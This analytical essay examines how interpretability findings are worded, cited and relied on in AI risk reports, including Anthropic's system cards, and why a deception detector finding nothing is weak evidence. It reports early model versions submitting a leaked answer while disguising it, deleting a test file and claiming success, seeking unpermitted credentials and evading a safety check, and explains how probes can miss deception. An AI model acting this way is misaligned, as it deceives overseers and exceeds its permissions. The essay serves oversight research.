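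Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. They measured whether a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method supports, but a strongly worded finding can still be correct. One of their anonymous examples is a paper that claims to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, and several groups have replicated its results. They offer their checklist for matching wording to evidence and ask people not to use it to score past work.

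This warning is a context-of-use statement for the audit. Someone who cites the audit to show that half of interpretability research is unsupported would be using it to support a claim it didn't test.

### Validation without identification

In a second, more specific audit from May 2026, Lin and Liu (2026) check whether researchers who make causal claims disclose the assumptions those claims need. They take the idea from economics. An economist who claims that a training course raises wages has to explain why the people who took it are comparable to those who didn't. If the more ambitious workers signed up, their wages might have risen anyway. The assumption that rules this out is called an identification assumption, because without it the data can't distinguish the effect of the course from the effect of ambition.

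Interpretability methods need such assumptions too. Patching, for example, assumes that the change doesn't activate a parallel route through the model that normally does nothing. Lin and Liu argue that researchers often report a good score instead of stating the assumption, which they call "validation metric substitution". In a typical case, a team reports that patching a component greatly changes the output and concludes that it has found the mechanism. The effect is real, but it could have come through the parallel route, and a larger effect wouldn't make that less likely.

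An initial review covered ten papers, chosen deliberately and coded by one person. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a score in place of the assumptions, and three partly did so. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept scores and assumptions separate.

Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. Either 19 or 26 of the papers made the substitution, depending on how disagreements between the coders were resolved. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.26.

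Their firmest result, they say, is that none of the 30 papers has an identification section, but the coders had seen only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and would usually have missed a section in the main text. The evidence for missing sections therefore comes mostly from the first ten papers, where the coder did search the main text. The count of substitutions has the same weakness, since an author could make a bold claim in the abstract and state the assumptions in the main text.

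Under the stricter rule, all six autoencoder papers made the substitution, compared with two of the seven on activation patching. The numbers are small, but Lin and Liu think the difference is partly due to well-known critiques of patching, which would mean that criticism can change how a field writes.

### What happened to one set of caveats

Strong wording and careful caveats can appear in the same paper. Templeton and colleagues write of "features representing deception" in the abstract of their 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which reappeared as a preprint in May 2026. Joshi and colleagues use almost the same phrase as an example of level 3 wording.

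The results were also easy to retell. When the team amplified a feature for secrecy to five times its normal maximum, Claude planned to lie to the user. In another test, they asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude claimed it had, although it can't do that. When they amplified a feature for openness and honesty, Claude answered accurately instead.

Templeton and colleagues hoped that interpretability could one day be a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that looks safe in training will be safe in use. They wrote that the analysis would first have to hold on kinds of input the tool hadn't been built on, especially if anyone wanted to use it in a safety case. They were encouraged that features found using only text also responded to images, and that some responded both to discussions of a concept and to instances of it. But they called these observations very preliminary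 and cautioned against inferring too much. They also said they had not shown that any feature was useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly useful. They added that a feature for dangerous AI might be active simply because the model is explaining that it's harmless.

Two later papers bear on this caution. The critique *EIS XIII* made much the same distinction between scientific interest and practical use, and *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports the kind of test that the caution called for. It used a game that led 38 models to deceive, and examined autoencoder features in models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Features automatically labeled as related to deception failed both activation and steering tests. These results don't refute the findings on Claude, because those came from a different model and different autoencoders.

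Lin and Liu audited whether papers disclose their assumptions. They included the Claude study among their first ten papers and coded it as making no explicit statement of its assumptions, without mentioning its cautions. But in that study, Templeton and colleagues name two hypotheses that their approach depends on, and warn that the way an autoencoder splits concepts into features could mislead them. "Partial discussion", a category in Lin and Liu's scheme, seems a better fit.

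These examples can't show how often sources that cite the study also mention its limits. To measure that, someone would have to collect the papers, policy documents and news reports that cite it and count the ones that do.

### How citation can turn a hypothesis into a fact

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, published in the BMJ, Greenberg (2009) followed a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them.

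Ten of the papers had experimental data that bore directly on the claim. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported it, and the other six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these ten. Two of the six critical papers came from that same laboratory, so people seem to have ignored them because of what they reported rather than who wrote them.

Some of the change was in the wording. One paper had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits appear before other damage. Greenberg calls this citation transmutation, the conversion of a hypothesis into a fact by citation alone. In other cases, authors cited papers that didn't address the timing at all.

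Reviews then spread the claim without adding data. Greenberg counted chains of citations, where one paper cites a second, which cites a third, and found that 95% of the chains in the network passed through four reviews by the same research group. He also obtained nine funded grant proposals and found citation bias or invented facts in eight. In one, the applicants used the supposed early appearance of the protein to justify their proposed research.

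Greenberg didn't test whether the claim was true, and notes that people may reasonably interpret the same text differently. But the pattern also appears in cancer research. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports that supporters of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs cited one another heavily, while a paper questioning the operation's effectiveness received only two citations.

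Caveats don't always disappear, though. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) traced two claims, that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and that it uses 70% of the world's fresh water, through about 3,700 documents. In 9% of citation chains, a hedged claim became definite, for example when "40–45%" turned into "40%", and in about 8% a definite claim became hedged. More worrying, 60–80% of chains ended in a document that had no supporting data or didn't contain the number at all.

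They also found that some authors cited the figure for water that irrigation withdraws as the amount it consumes, although part of the withdrawn water returns to rivers and the ground. These authors changed the meaning of the number but not its value, which is the closest parallel to context-of-use creep in any of these studies.

Neither interpretability audit followed claims from one paper to the next, so neither can show that citation is making claims stronger in this field. But if the first audit is right that strongly worded claims seldom come with a hedge, overstatement may depend less on later authors strengthening what they cite. A later author could quote the original sentence exactly and still repeat a stronger claim than the experiment supported.

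### When specialists read the words correctly

Specialists can reply that none of this misleads them. In their papers, "encodes" often just means that a probe can read something from the activations, and "the circuit" means the circuit that the researchers found. Joshi and colleagues accept that both may be conventions. Their own paper follows the first in its checklist for authors, which treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, but its audit instructions put "encodes" at level 3. An author who described a probing result this way would pass the checklist but be given the largest possible gap in the audit.

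Researchers use "encodes" in both a weak sense, that a probe can read the information from the model, and a strong one, that the model uses that information. This causes little trouble until somebody has to act on the difference. Suppose a paper reports, based on a probe, that a model encodes refusal in its twentieth layer. That result is enough for an engineer who wants to predict refusals by reading the layer, but one who wants to make the model refuse more reliably by changing the layer needs evidence from an intervention. Although both engineers are specialists, the second could be misled by the word.

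Readers outside the field don't know the convention, so they are likely to take the words at face value. Joshi and colleagues chose their scoring rules partly with these readers in mind, including policymakers who cite papers. To test how these readers actually understand the words, researchers could show the same sentences to specialists and policy staff and ask both groups what they would expect to happen if someone switched the feature off.

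An outside reader who is unsure can check the paper's method only if there is a citation to follow. Puy and colleagues found that policy documents rarely cited any source for the irrigation figures.

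## How interpretability results enter release decisions

When an AI developer studies its own model, its researchers' results can go straight into the documents it publishes with the model, so a hypothesis can come to be treated as fact without a chain of citations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes enough detail for outsiders to follow some of these results from experiment to conclusion. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026.

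Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model has about 30 pages of white-box analysis. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report from the same day, Anthropic combined those results with other evidence to judge how likely the model is to cause serious harm by acting on its own. It concluded that this risk was very low, though higher than for its earlier models.

The company released an early version of the model to its own staff on 24 February, and in April it gave a small number of partner organisations access for defensive cybersecurity work. It decided against a general release largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The interpretability results bear on whether the model has harmful tendencies that ordinary tests don't reveal, rather than on what it can do.

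### What the researchers measured

Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They also made steering vectors for emotions and personality traits, for example by comparing the model's activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions. Their third tool, an activation verbalizer, is an earlier version of Mythos Preview trained to summarise in words the activations at a single token.

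Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can make up details. The researchers therefore looked for concepts it mentioned consistently, especially across several tokens, and they regard such a pattern as "solid evidence" that the model represents the concept. Repetition supports that fairly modest claim but not a claim about the model's intentions, because the verbalizer may only be repeating what is in the transcript.

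The researchers ran these analyses on various early versions of the model, and Anthropic cautions that the behaviour they examined may not be typical of the final version. The researchers also found that the later stages of training often changed how an individual feature affected behaviour. A feature that made an early version more careful might therefore do something else in the version that Anthropic released.

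One use of the features was to search training transcripts. The researchers picked features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged a transcript if one of these features was more active in it than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers removed groups where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction about it, and people read the most worrying of the remaining transcripts.

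The search produced useful findings. In one transcript, the model had to delete some files but lacked a tool for it because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this. The workaround solved the task, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions. The label doesn't have to be right for this kind of search, because someone reads the transcript anyway. The results support Anthropic's description of them as case studies and as evidence that the method can be useful.

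### Features active during known misconduct

Much of the other white-box work started with transcripts in which the model had already misbehaved. In one, the model lacked the credentials it needed to sign a piece of code and said so. The user insisted that it had managed to do this before. The model then searched for credentials it had no permission to use, and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for security risks was active from early in the search, and another for unsafe or risky code was most active when the model proposed reading the memory.

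Anthropic writes that the features and the verbalizer gave evidence that the model was somewhat aware that its actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary, but neither gave clear evidence that it knew they were explicitly wrong.

The researchers then steered the model with the unsafe-code feature. When they suppressed it, the model pursued the task by ordinary means and searched for credentials less. Amplifying it also reduced the searching, but because the model stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering made misconduct more likely and strong steering made it less likely. Anthropic explains this by saying that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. Someone who sees only that the feature was active therefore can't tell whether it was encouraging the misconduct or inhibiting it.

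The best-supported causal finding in the card is that, surprisingly, steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. The researchers cut off real coding sessions just before the model took a destructive action, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete, and then steered the model as it continued. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Positive emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions in unsteered sessions, which is consistent with the steering result. However, the finding covers only one kind of misconduct, in an early version of the model where that misconduct was more common.

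These are all positive findings, in which a feature was active or an intervention had an effect. They can help explain misconduct that someone has already found. For a release decision, people more often want a negative finding, that researchers looked for signs of hidden misconduct and found none.

### Two readings of an inactive feature

The system card has two cases in which a feature that might have been active wasn't, and Anthropic interprets them differently.

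In the first case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic describes as "suggesting that this was genuinely accidental". The model then submitted the leaked answer and widened the margin of error around it to avoid looking suspicious. Features related to cheating were strongly active once it had seen the answer.

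In the second case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. On roughly 10% of the tokens, the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how a grader would score its work. No autoencoder feature for grader awareness was active. Here the researchers trusted the verbalizer and suspected the autoencoder had missed something, perhaps because it was too small to have learned the relevant feature.

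Both readings are reasonable. In the first case, the cheating features were active later in the same transcript, so the autoencoder evidently had features for cheating. In the second, the researchers had reason to doubt the autoencoder because of what they found with another tool. But they had both clues only because the model had done something wrong and they were examining that transcript closely. They would have neither clue for a model that had done nothing visibly wrong.

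### Where the card's summary goes further than its analysis

The system card's discussion of alignment (whether a model's aims and conduct match what its developer intended) opens with a summary that many readers will probably treat as the findings. Two statements in that summary go further than the analysis they summarise.

The first is about three episodes in which early versions of the model concealed what they were doing. In the summary, Anthropic writes that features for concealment and manipulation indicate that these versions "were aware their actions were deceptive". One of the episodes appears to be a case that the card analyses in detail 60 pages later, in which a safety check blocked the model from using a dangerous setting and the model tried to get around the check. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active there too. But the verbalizer described the workaround as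 something the task legitimately required, and Anthropic concludes that the features indicate that the model is evading a check, "but not that it thinks circumvention is wrong".

The evidence for the other two episodes is stronger, partly because the model's visible text reveals so much. The text describes one of the model's own plans as "sneaky", and in the leaked-answer episode it includes reasoning that the margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The white-box results for these two episodes mostly agree with the visible text.

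The other difference is in the figure for how often the model showed signs of recognising a test. Such recognition, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may make a model behave better than it otherwise would. In the researchers' automated behavioural audits, another AI model plays a user and tries to provoke bad behaviour. They applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the audited model's turns to look for awareness it didn't express, leaving out scenarios that openly mentioned testing. Of the remaining turns, 83.0% had no sign of awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% had signs of it, mostly unexpressed.

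A single audit can contain several separate conversations. About 29% of conversations had some unexpressed awareness of being tested, and 71.3% had none. Anthropic reports that a majority of whole audit transcripts had some. The summary says there is evidence that the model privately considers whether it's being tested in "about 29% of transcripts", which matches the count by conversation. That may well be the better unit, since some audits end with a debriefing that discusses the test openly, but a reader who takes "transcripts" to mean whole audits will get a figure that is too low.

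In the summary, Anthropic says the rate is low enough that, together with its other evidence, it believes it has a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations. That conclusion depends on how much awareness the verbalizer misses. The researchers checked for false alarms by applying the verbalizer to 465 transcripts of real coding work inside the company, where it detected awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns. For misses, they report only a rough check. They split the turns with signs of awareness by whether the model mentioned a test, the verbalizer detected awareness, or both, which shows how often the verbalizer found nothing when the model mentioned a test. But awareness may be easier to detect when the model is about to express it, so this doesn't establish how much unexpressed awareness the verbalizer misses. A second tool, a probe for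 evaluation awareness, was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

### From modest increases to no increase

The researchers also tested whether evaluation awareness was improving the model's behaviour. They used pairs of prompts to make vectors for test awareness, sensitivity to being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. They then suppressed each vector during the automated audits, about as strongly as they could without making the model's output strange. As a control, they did the same with vectors for irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station versus leaving it.

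With evaluation awareness suppressed, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved somewhat more. The largest increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse it, with smaller increases in following harmful instructions from whoever had set it up and in deceiving users without being asked to. Anthropic adds that no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and that the model still misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without suppression. The control vectors had smaller effects, or effects that the researchers could not distinguish from chance, so evaluation awareness probably improved the model's test results a little.

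In the risk report, Anthropic calls this method "realism steering" and cites the result in a section on evaluation awareness (5.4.3) and again in its overall assessment of alignment (section 6).

| Passage | How Anthropic words the result | Limits stated there |
|---|---|---|
| System card, detailed results | Increases in misuse, compliance with harmful instructions and, slightly, deception | An early version of the model; slightly different audit scenarios |
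| Risk report, section 5.4.3 | Modest increases in some misaligned behaviour; "limited" effects on deception | No direct evidence that the method would reliably detect hidden misalignment |
| Risk report, section 6 | No "increase in risk-relevant behavior" | None for this result |

The wording in section 6 is partly defensible. The risk report covers harm that a model causes on its own initiative and explicitly excludes deliberate misuse by people, so the largest of the increases falls outside its scope. Deception is harder to exclude, because a model that conceals what it's doing is central to the kind of harm the report covers. Anthropic could reply that the increase in deception was tiny and came from marginal changes in the grades, but that would justify writing "no substantial increase", and "no increase" would still be a small overclaim.

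Section 6 omits a more important caveat. The experiment measured how the model's behaviour changed when researchers suppressed certain vectors. In section 6, Anthropic writes that it has no evidence connecting the model's known misconduct to a hidden goal, and cites the experiment as one of two reasons to think that evaluation awareness doesn't undermine this conclusion. The experiment is a good reason only if suppressing the vectors would have exposed a hidden goal. The caveat appears fourteen pages earlier, where Anthropic writes of this method that "we do not have direct evidence that realism steering would reliably detect such misalignment". It adds that published research gives the method some general support, but that nobody has shown that this support extends to Anthropic's own settings, and that it didn't use the method in its most realistic audits.

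The setting changes as well. The risk report quotes the system card's account of the experiment, but the quotation begins one sentence after the card mentions that the researchers used a previous version of the model. Nothing in the quotation is false, but a reader could easily assume that the experiment used the final version, since the risk report is about that version. This is context-of-use creep in both question and setting, and it occurs in a document whose authors had written down the relevant limits themselves.

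The same kind of test also contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model to staff in February. Before the release, Anthropic held a 24-hour review that included about a dozen quick assessments, one of which was a set of audits with evaluation awareness suppressed. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning harmful aims that the model pursues consistently across situations, and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, during internal use.

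The misses don't show that suppressing evaluation awareness failed. Anthropic attributes them to other problems, such as the difficulty of simulating very long coding sessions and the short time available. It also believes the misconduct came from reckless attempts to finish a task, not from a hidden goal. But the review as a whole produced a clean result that didn't hold in the setting where staff then used the model.

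### What "further reassured" refers to

Another sentence in the risk report relies on interpretability work on earlier models. In section 5.1.2, Anthropic argues that its way of building models probably doesn't tend to produce dangerous hidden goals, because people have used its previous models widely without any sign of them. It concludes that Mythos Preview probably doesn't have such goals either. Anthropic gives this argument less weight than it did for earlier models because Mythos Preview is a bigger step up in capability.

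Anthropic also points out a gap in the argument. A model could avoid all suspicious behavior for months to escape detection, in which case its good record would prove little. Anthropic considers this very unlikely, mainly because its earlier models weren't good at acting covertly. It adds that it is "further reassured by the limited amount of white-box interpretability-based investigation" on recent models, and refers readers to "relevant system cards".

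The sentence is hedged, but it comes where behavioural evidence is weakest. If a model never misbehaves where anyone can see it, watching it for longer won't help much, but looking inside it might. So a reader has good reason to ask what the researchers looked for, and Anthropic doesn't name a result here or explain what would have worried it.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, contains an almost identical sentence. That version refers to investigations on "recent models like Claude Opus 4.5", so a reader at least knows one system card to check. The April report omits the example, so a reader who wants to check the claim has to look through several cards, which cover rather different topics.

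| Model | White-box topics in its system card |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | How internal representations changed during training; suppressing and probing evaluation awareness |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Follow-up of isolated cases of deception by omission; confusion of role-play with deception; suppressing evaluation awareness |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Suppressing evaluation awareness; estimating unexpressed awareness; comparing the internals of models |
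| Claude Mythos Preview | Searching training transcripts; analysing reckless and concealed actions; measuring and suppressing evaluation awareness |

In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic used interpretability to follow up known cases, including some in which the model left out concerning information about Anthropic. This kind of follow-up can help explain a deception that someone has already noticed, which is a different task from detecting an unnoticed one. The heading "Internal conflation of roleplay with deception" suggests why a feature that seems to represent deception needs checking before anyone relies on it.

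Some of the older findings are not obviously reassuring. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model's representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. If anything, this gives people a reason to trust the model's test results less.

Suppressing evaluation awareness is the only experiment that appears in all four cards. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried it on several kinds of test, including ones for deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic describes its latest result as similar to those for previous models. Repeating the experiment gives stronger evidence that the modest effect is real, but not that the method would detect a hidden goal, unless at least one of the models is known to have one.

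The February report also has a section called "Exploratory interpretability investigations", and "exploratory" is the right word for this kind of evidence. The section is part of the argument that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic also lists interpretability, alongside simulated scenarios, real use and outside testing, as part of an assessment that "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals". Anthropic says that none of its main claims is enough without the others. But the main claim leaves out the word "exploratory" and refers only to "interpretability investigations".

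METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed two versions of the February report. In its review of the first version, METR repeats that claim in Anthropic's words and attributes it to Anthropic. The April report has no section with "exploratory" in its title.

### How much the conclusion depends on this evidence

The overall judgement on Mythos Preview probably doesn't depend much on interpretability. Anthropic calls real internal use its primary protection against being misled by evaluation awareness, because a model can't mistake real work for a test in the same way. Anthropic's argument that the model has no unknown harmful tendencies relies mainly on this use and on tests suggesting that the model is bad at keeping secrets. Anthropic claims only moderate confidence in the result. Most of the argument in section 6 would remain without the clause about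 suppressing evaluation awareness.

Interpretability evidence has the most influence on the assessment of extreme or adversarial situations, where the other evidence is weakest. Anthropic concedes that real internal use may not include enough of these situations, so it relies on audits for them. It cites the suppression experiment as "some evidence" against the kind of misalignment that appears only when a situation seems real. It also reports that its audit failed to detect the most recent model it had deliberately trained to misbehave.

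Readers can't tell exactly how much influence the interpretability evidence has on the report's judgement. For each of six ways that the model might contribute to serious harm, the report grades the factors that reduce the risk as weak or moderate. The model's likely lack of harmful tendencies is graded as a moderate factor in five of the six and a weak one in the other. Interpretability has no grade of its own because its results are part of the evidence for that factor. A separate grade would let readers see how the judgement would change if the interpretability evidence turned out to be worthless.

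A 2025 framework for AI in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has a similar tension. It treats evidence from explainability tools, which are meant to show why a system gave a particular output, as "corroborative rather than conclusive", but also as core safety evidence. Both can be right, since an argument may need several kinds of support even if none of them is conclusive. But anyone who uses the framework has to decide what to do when the explainability evidence is missing or contradicts the other evidence. If neither would change the decision, it's hard to see in what sense the explainability evidence was core.

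"Further reassured" also implies that the investigations supported other evidence, and Anthropic deserves credit for describing them as limited. Readers can compare sections 5.4.3 and 6 only because the company published that caveat and the increases in misbehaviour that make its later wording look too strong. All of these documents come from one company, so they don't show whether other developers use such evidence more carefully.

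In the first version of the risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. Three days later, it changed this to an achievable path to "significant improvement" and limited the claim to the kinds of failure it had identified in Mythos Preview. It left the "further reassured" sentence unchanged.

### The system cards that followed

Anthropic's next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, came out on 16 April. It refers back to the Mythos Preview card for white-box methods that had been new nine days earlier. This is normal and avoids repetition, but readers may have to open the older card to find a method's limits.

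The results can also change from one model to the next. According to the website All Things How, suppressing evaluation awareness increased deceptive behaviour more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. If so, the mild result for Mythos Preview was a poor guide to the next release, and no one could safely assume that later results would also be "in line with previous models".

In the summary of the Claude Sonnet 5 card, dated 30 June, Anthropic writes that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use. It adds that this awareness has so far shown "only modest behavioral effects", but that it wants to watch the trend closely. The modest effects are some evidence of how far the model uses this information, but they include only what the tests could detect. As models recognise tests more easily, developers have a greater need to know how well those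 tests detect concealed behaviour.

The summaries of later cards also rely on comparisons with other models. In the May card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic begins its overall conclusion on severe risks by saying that the model is no more capable than the company's best existing model. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it had assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows "no new concerning alignment properties". Such a comparison can be sound, but it carries over any uncertainty in the earlier assessment. A reader who wants to know what supports "very low" for Opus 5 has to go back at least to the assessment of Fable 5.

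The summary for Fable 5 erred in the opposite direction from the Mythos Preview documents. It described the alignment risk as "low", while the section it summarised described it as "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June, evidently after someone compared the two passages. The same check on the Mythos Preview documents would have caught both the 29% of "transcripts" and the missing caveat in section 6.

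## Why finding no sign of deception is weak evidence that there is none

When researchers look inside a model and find no sign of deception, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to find deception if it was there. Anthropic admitted that it had no direct evidence of this likelihood for one of its methods, the suppression of evaluation awareness. Most interpretability tools also lack such evidence.

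### What a clean result does to the odds

Suppose someone thinks, before any testing, that a model has a hidden tendency to deceive with probability p. A test detects such a tendency with sensitivity s, and it wrongly flags a share f of honest models (the false-positive rate). A deceptive model therefore passes with probability 1 − s, and an honest one with probability 1 − f. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model is deceptive, given that it passed, is

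p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive, and a test catches 90% of the deceptive models but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Ten deceptive models pass, along with 855 of the 900 honest ones, so about 1.2% of the models that pass are deceptive (10 out of 865). Passing a test that catches fewer deceptive models is much weaker evidence that a model is honest.

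| Sensitivity | Probability of deception if the test finds nothing | Probability of deception if the test flags the model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 18% |

When a test that catches half of all deceptive models flags a model, the probability that the model is deceptive rises from 10% to 53%. When the same test finds nothing, the probability falls only to 5.5%. If the test caught only 10% of deceptive models, a clean result would barely change the probability, and if it caught 5%, the same as its false-positive rate, a clean result wouldn't change it.

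The false-positive rate matters much less when interpreting a clean result. If s is 90% and f rises from 5% to 50%, the answer rises only from 1.2% to 2.2%. Unfortunately, false alarms are the easier error to measure, because researchers have plenty of ordinary conversations in which to count them, as Anthropic did for its activation verbalizer.

A low starting probability can also hide how little a test contributes. Someone who starts at 1%, runs a test with a sensitivity of 10% and finds nothing ends up at about 0.95%. That looks better than the 1.2% in the table, but the test lowered the probability by only about 0.05 percentage points.

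### How much of the model the search covered

Researchers can only find what is in the part of the model they examine. In a hypothetical example from Barez and colleagues, a team announces that it found no deception circuit, but it analyzed only 30% of the model's computations, so a circuit may be in the other 70%.

Suppose the tool covers 30% of the model and detects 90% of the deceptive mechanisms in that part. If a deceptive mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, the chance of finding it is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%. With p and f as before, a clean result lowers the probability of deception from 10% to about 7.9%. Even if the tool detected every deceptive mechanism in the part it covers, a clean result would lower the probability only to about 7.6%.

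A team that starts where deception is most likely to be found will do better, if it's right about where that is. Barez and colleagues give the example of a safety team that gets this wrong. It examines the 1,000 autoencoder features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model is safer. But features with harmless-sounding labels can also contribute to deception, and the team never examined those.

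The 30% figure is also generous, because Barez and colleagues ask readers to assume that anyone can measure coverage. It isn't clear what fraction of Claude Mythos Preview's computations an autoencoder on a single layer covers, or how to measure it.

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state what share of the behaviours, features or computations they examined, name their tools and the tools' limits, and word negative findings accordingly. For example, they would replace "no deception circuit exists" with "no deception circuit was found within nodes and edges with top-10% attribution scores". (An attribution score estimates how much a component contributes to the output.) If researchers searched a replacement model, such as an autoencoder, which may compute things differently from the original, Barez and colleagues think they can say only that they didn't find the mechanism in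 the replacement, a claim they call "far from a useful guarantee".

This wording is clearly better because readers can see where the team looked, but it still leaves out how sensitive the search was. The 10% of components with the highest scores might contain nearly all deception circuits or very few of them, and readers can't tell which without knowing how often the same search finds a circuit that is known to be there.

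### Differences that a probe can't see

Complete coverage wouldn't be enough either, because a tool can read an activation and discard the information that would reveal deception. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves this for probes as part of a general theory of what evaluators can establish.

If a probe gives different readings for a model's internal states on two inputs, the states must differ, because the probe always gives the same reading for the same state. If the readings are equal, the states may be identical, or the probe may give the same reading for different states. Equal readings therefore prove that the states are identical only if the probe gives a different reading for every different state.

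The proof is nearly trivial, but it applies to ordinary probes. A linear probe on Gemma 2 2B reduces an activation vector x with 2,304 entries to a single number, w · x, where w is the probe's weight vector. Changing x in any direction perpendicular to w leaves that number the same, and there are 2,303 independent directions like this. An honest answer and a deceptive one could therefore get the same low score even though their activations are far apart. A tool that lost no information would have to preserve the equivalent of all 2,304 numbers, and people use probes because they can't interpret those numbers.

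Mahran's result means that a probe that finds no deception can't make us certain there is none, though the finding may still be evidence. The result doesn't estimate how often a probe merges the states that matter. Mahran also acknowledges that real tools are noisy, while the theory treats two states as either merged or separate.

### Why nobody knows the sensitivity

The obvious way to measure s is to try the detector on known cases of deception and count how many it catches. To claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of cases, researchers need it to catch all 29 of 29 independent cases. If the true miss rate were 10%, the detector would catch all 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. With 28 cases the probability would be 5.2%, just above the 5% limit. If the detector misses one case, researchers need 46 cases in total. Transcripts from a single model trained to tell one particular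 lie are not independent, so 29 of them are closer to one case than to 29.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack the labelled examples of strategic deception they need to evaluate a detector. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something. To label an answer as strategically deceptive, researchers have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and they can't determine either from the answer alone.

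Some deceptive behaviour involves no strategy. A stick insect's body misleads predators whatever the insect does, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and only this kind of deception resembles what people fear from advanced AI. It can be hard to tell which of these a model is closest to. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. But it may just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities, with no plan to conceal anything.

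Role play raises a different doubt, because a model that lies in a story may only be playing a part. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent who has covered up a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it also wrote stage directions about its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins. This would count as dishonest under MASK, though an actor who says the same lines isn't deceiving anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. They have similar doubts about the insider-trading scenario, in which a model plays a trading bot called Alpha. That scenario was one of the tests on which Apollo Research's probe did so well.

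A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model. Gemini went along with this and was very hard to talk out of it, so they think its beliefs about itself had really changed. If so, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling the model it could stop role-playing almost always got it to identify itself as Gemini again.

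Wrong labels produce a wrong value of s. Suppose a test set has 100 cases labelled as deceptive, of which 80 are role play and 20 are strategic. A detector that catches all the role play cases and half the strategic ones scores 90%. Someone who puts that score into the formula will conclude that a clean result leaves a 1.2% chance of strategic deception, when the correct figure is 5.5%.

### Attempts to get around the missing cases

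Smith and colleagues considered five ways around the problem and concluded that none of them fully solves it.

Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and an investigator could run a falsehood detector on a suspect model's answers to questions. But researchers would still have to establish what the model believes. It's also unclear how the detector should treat fiction, where a character can tell the truth about events that never happened.

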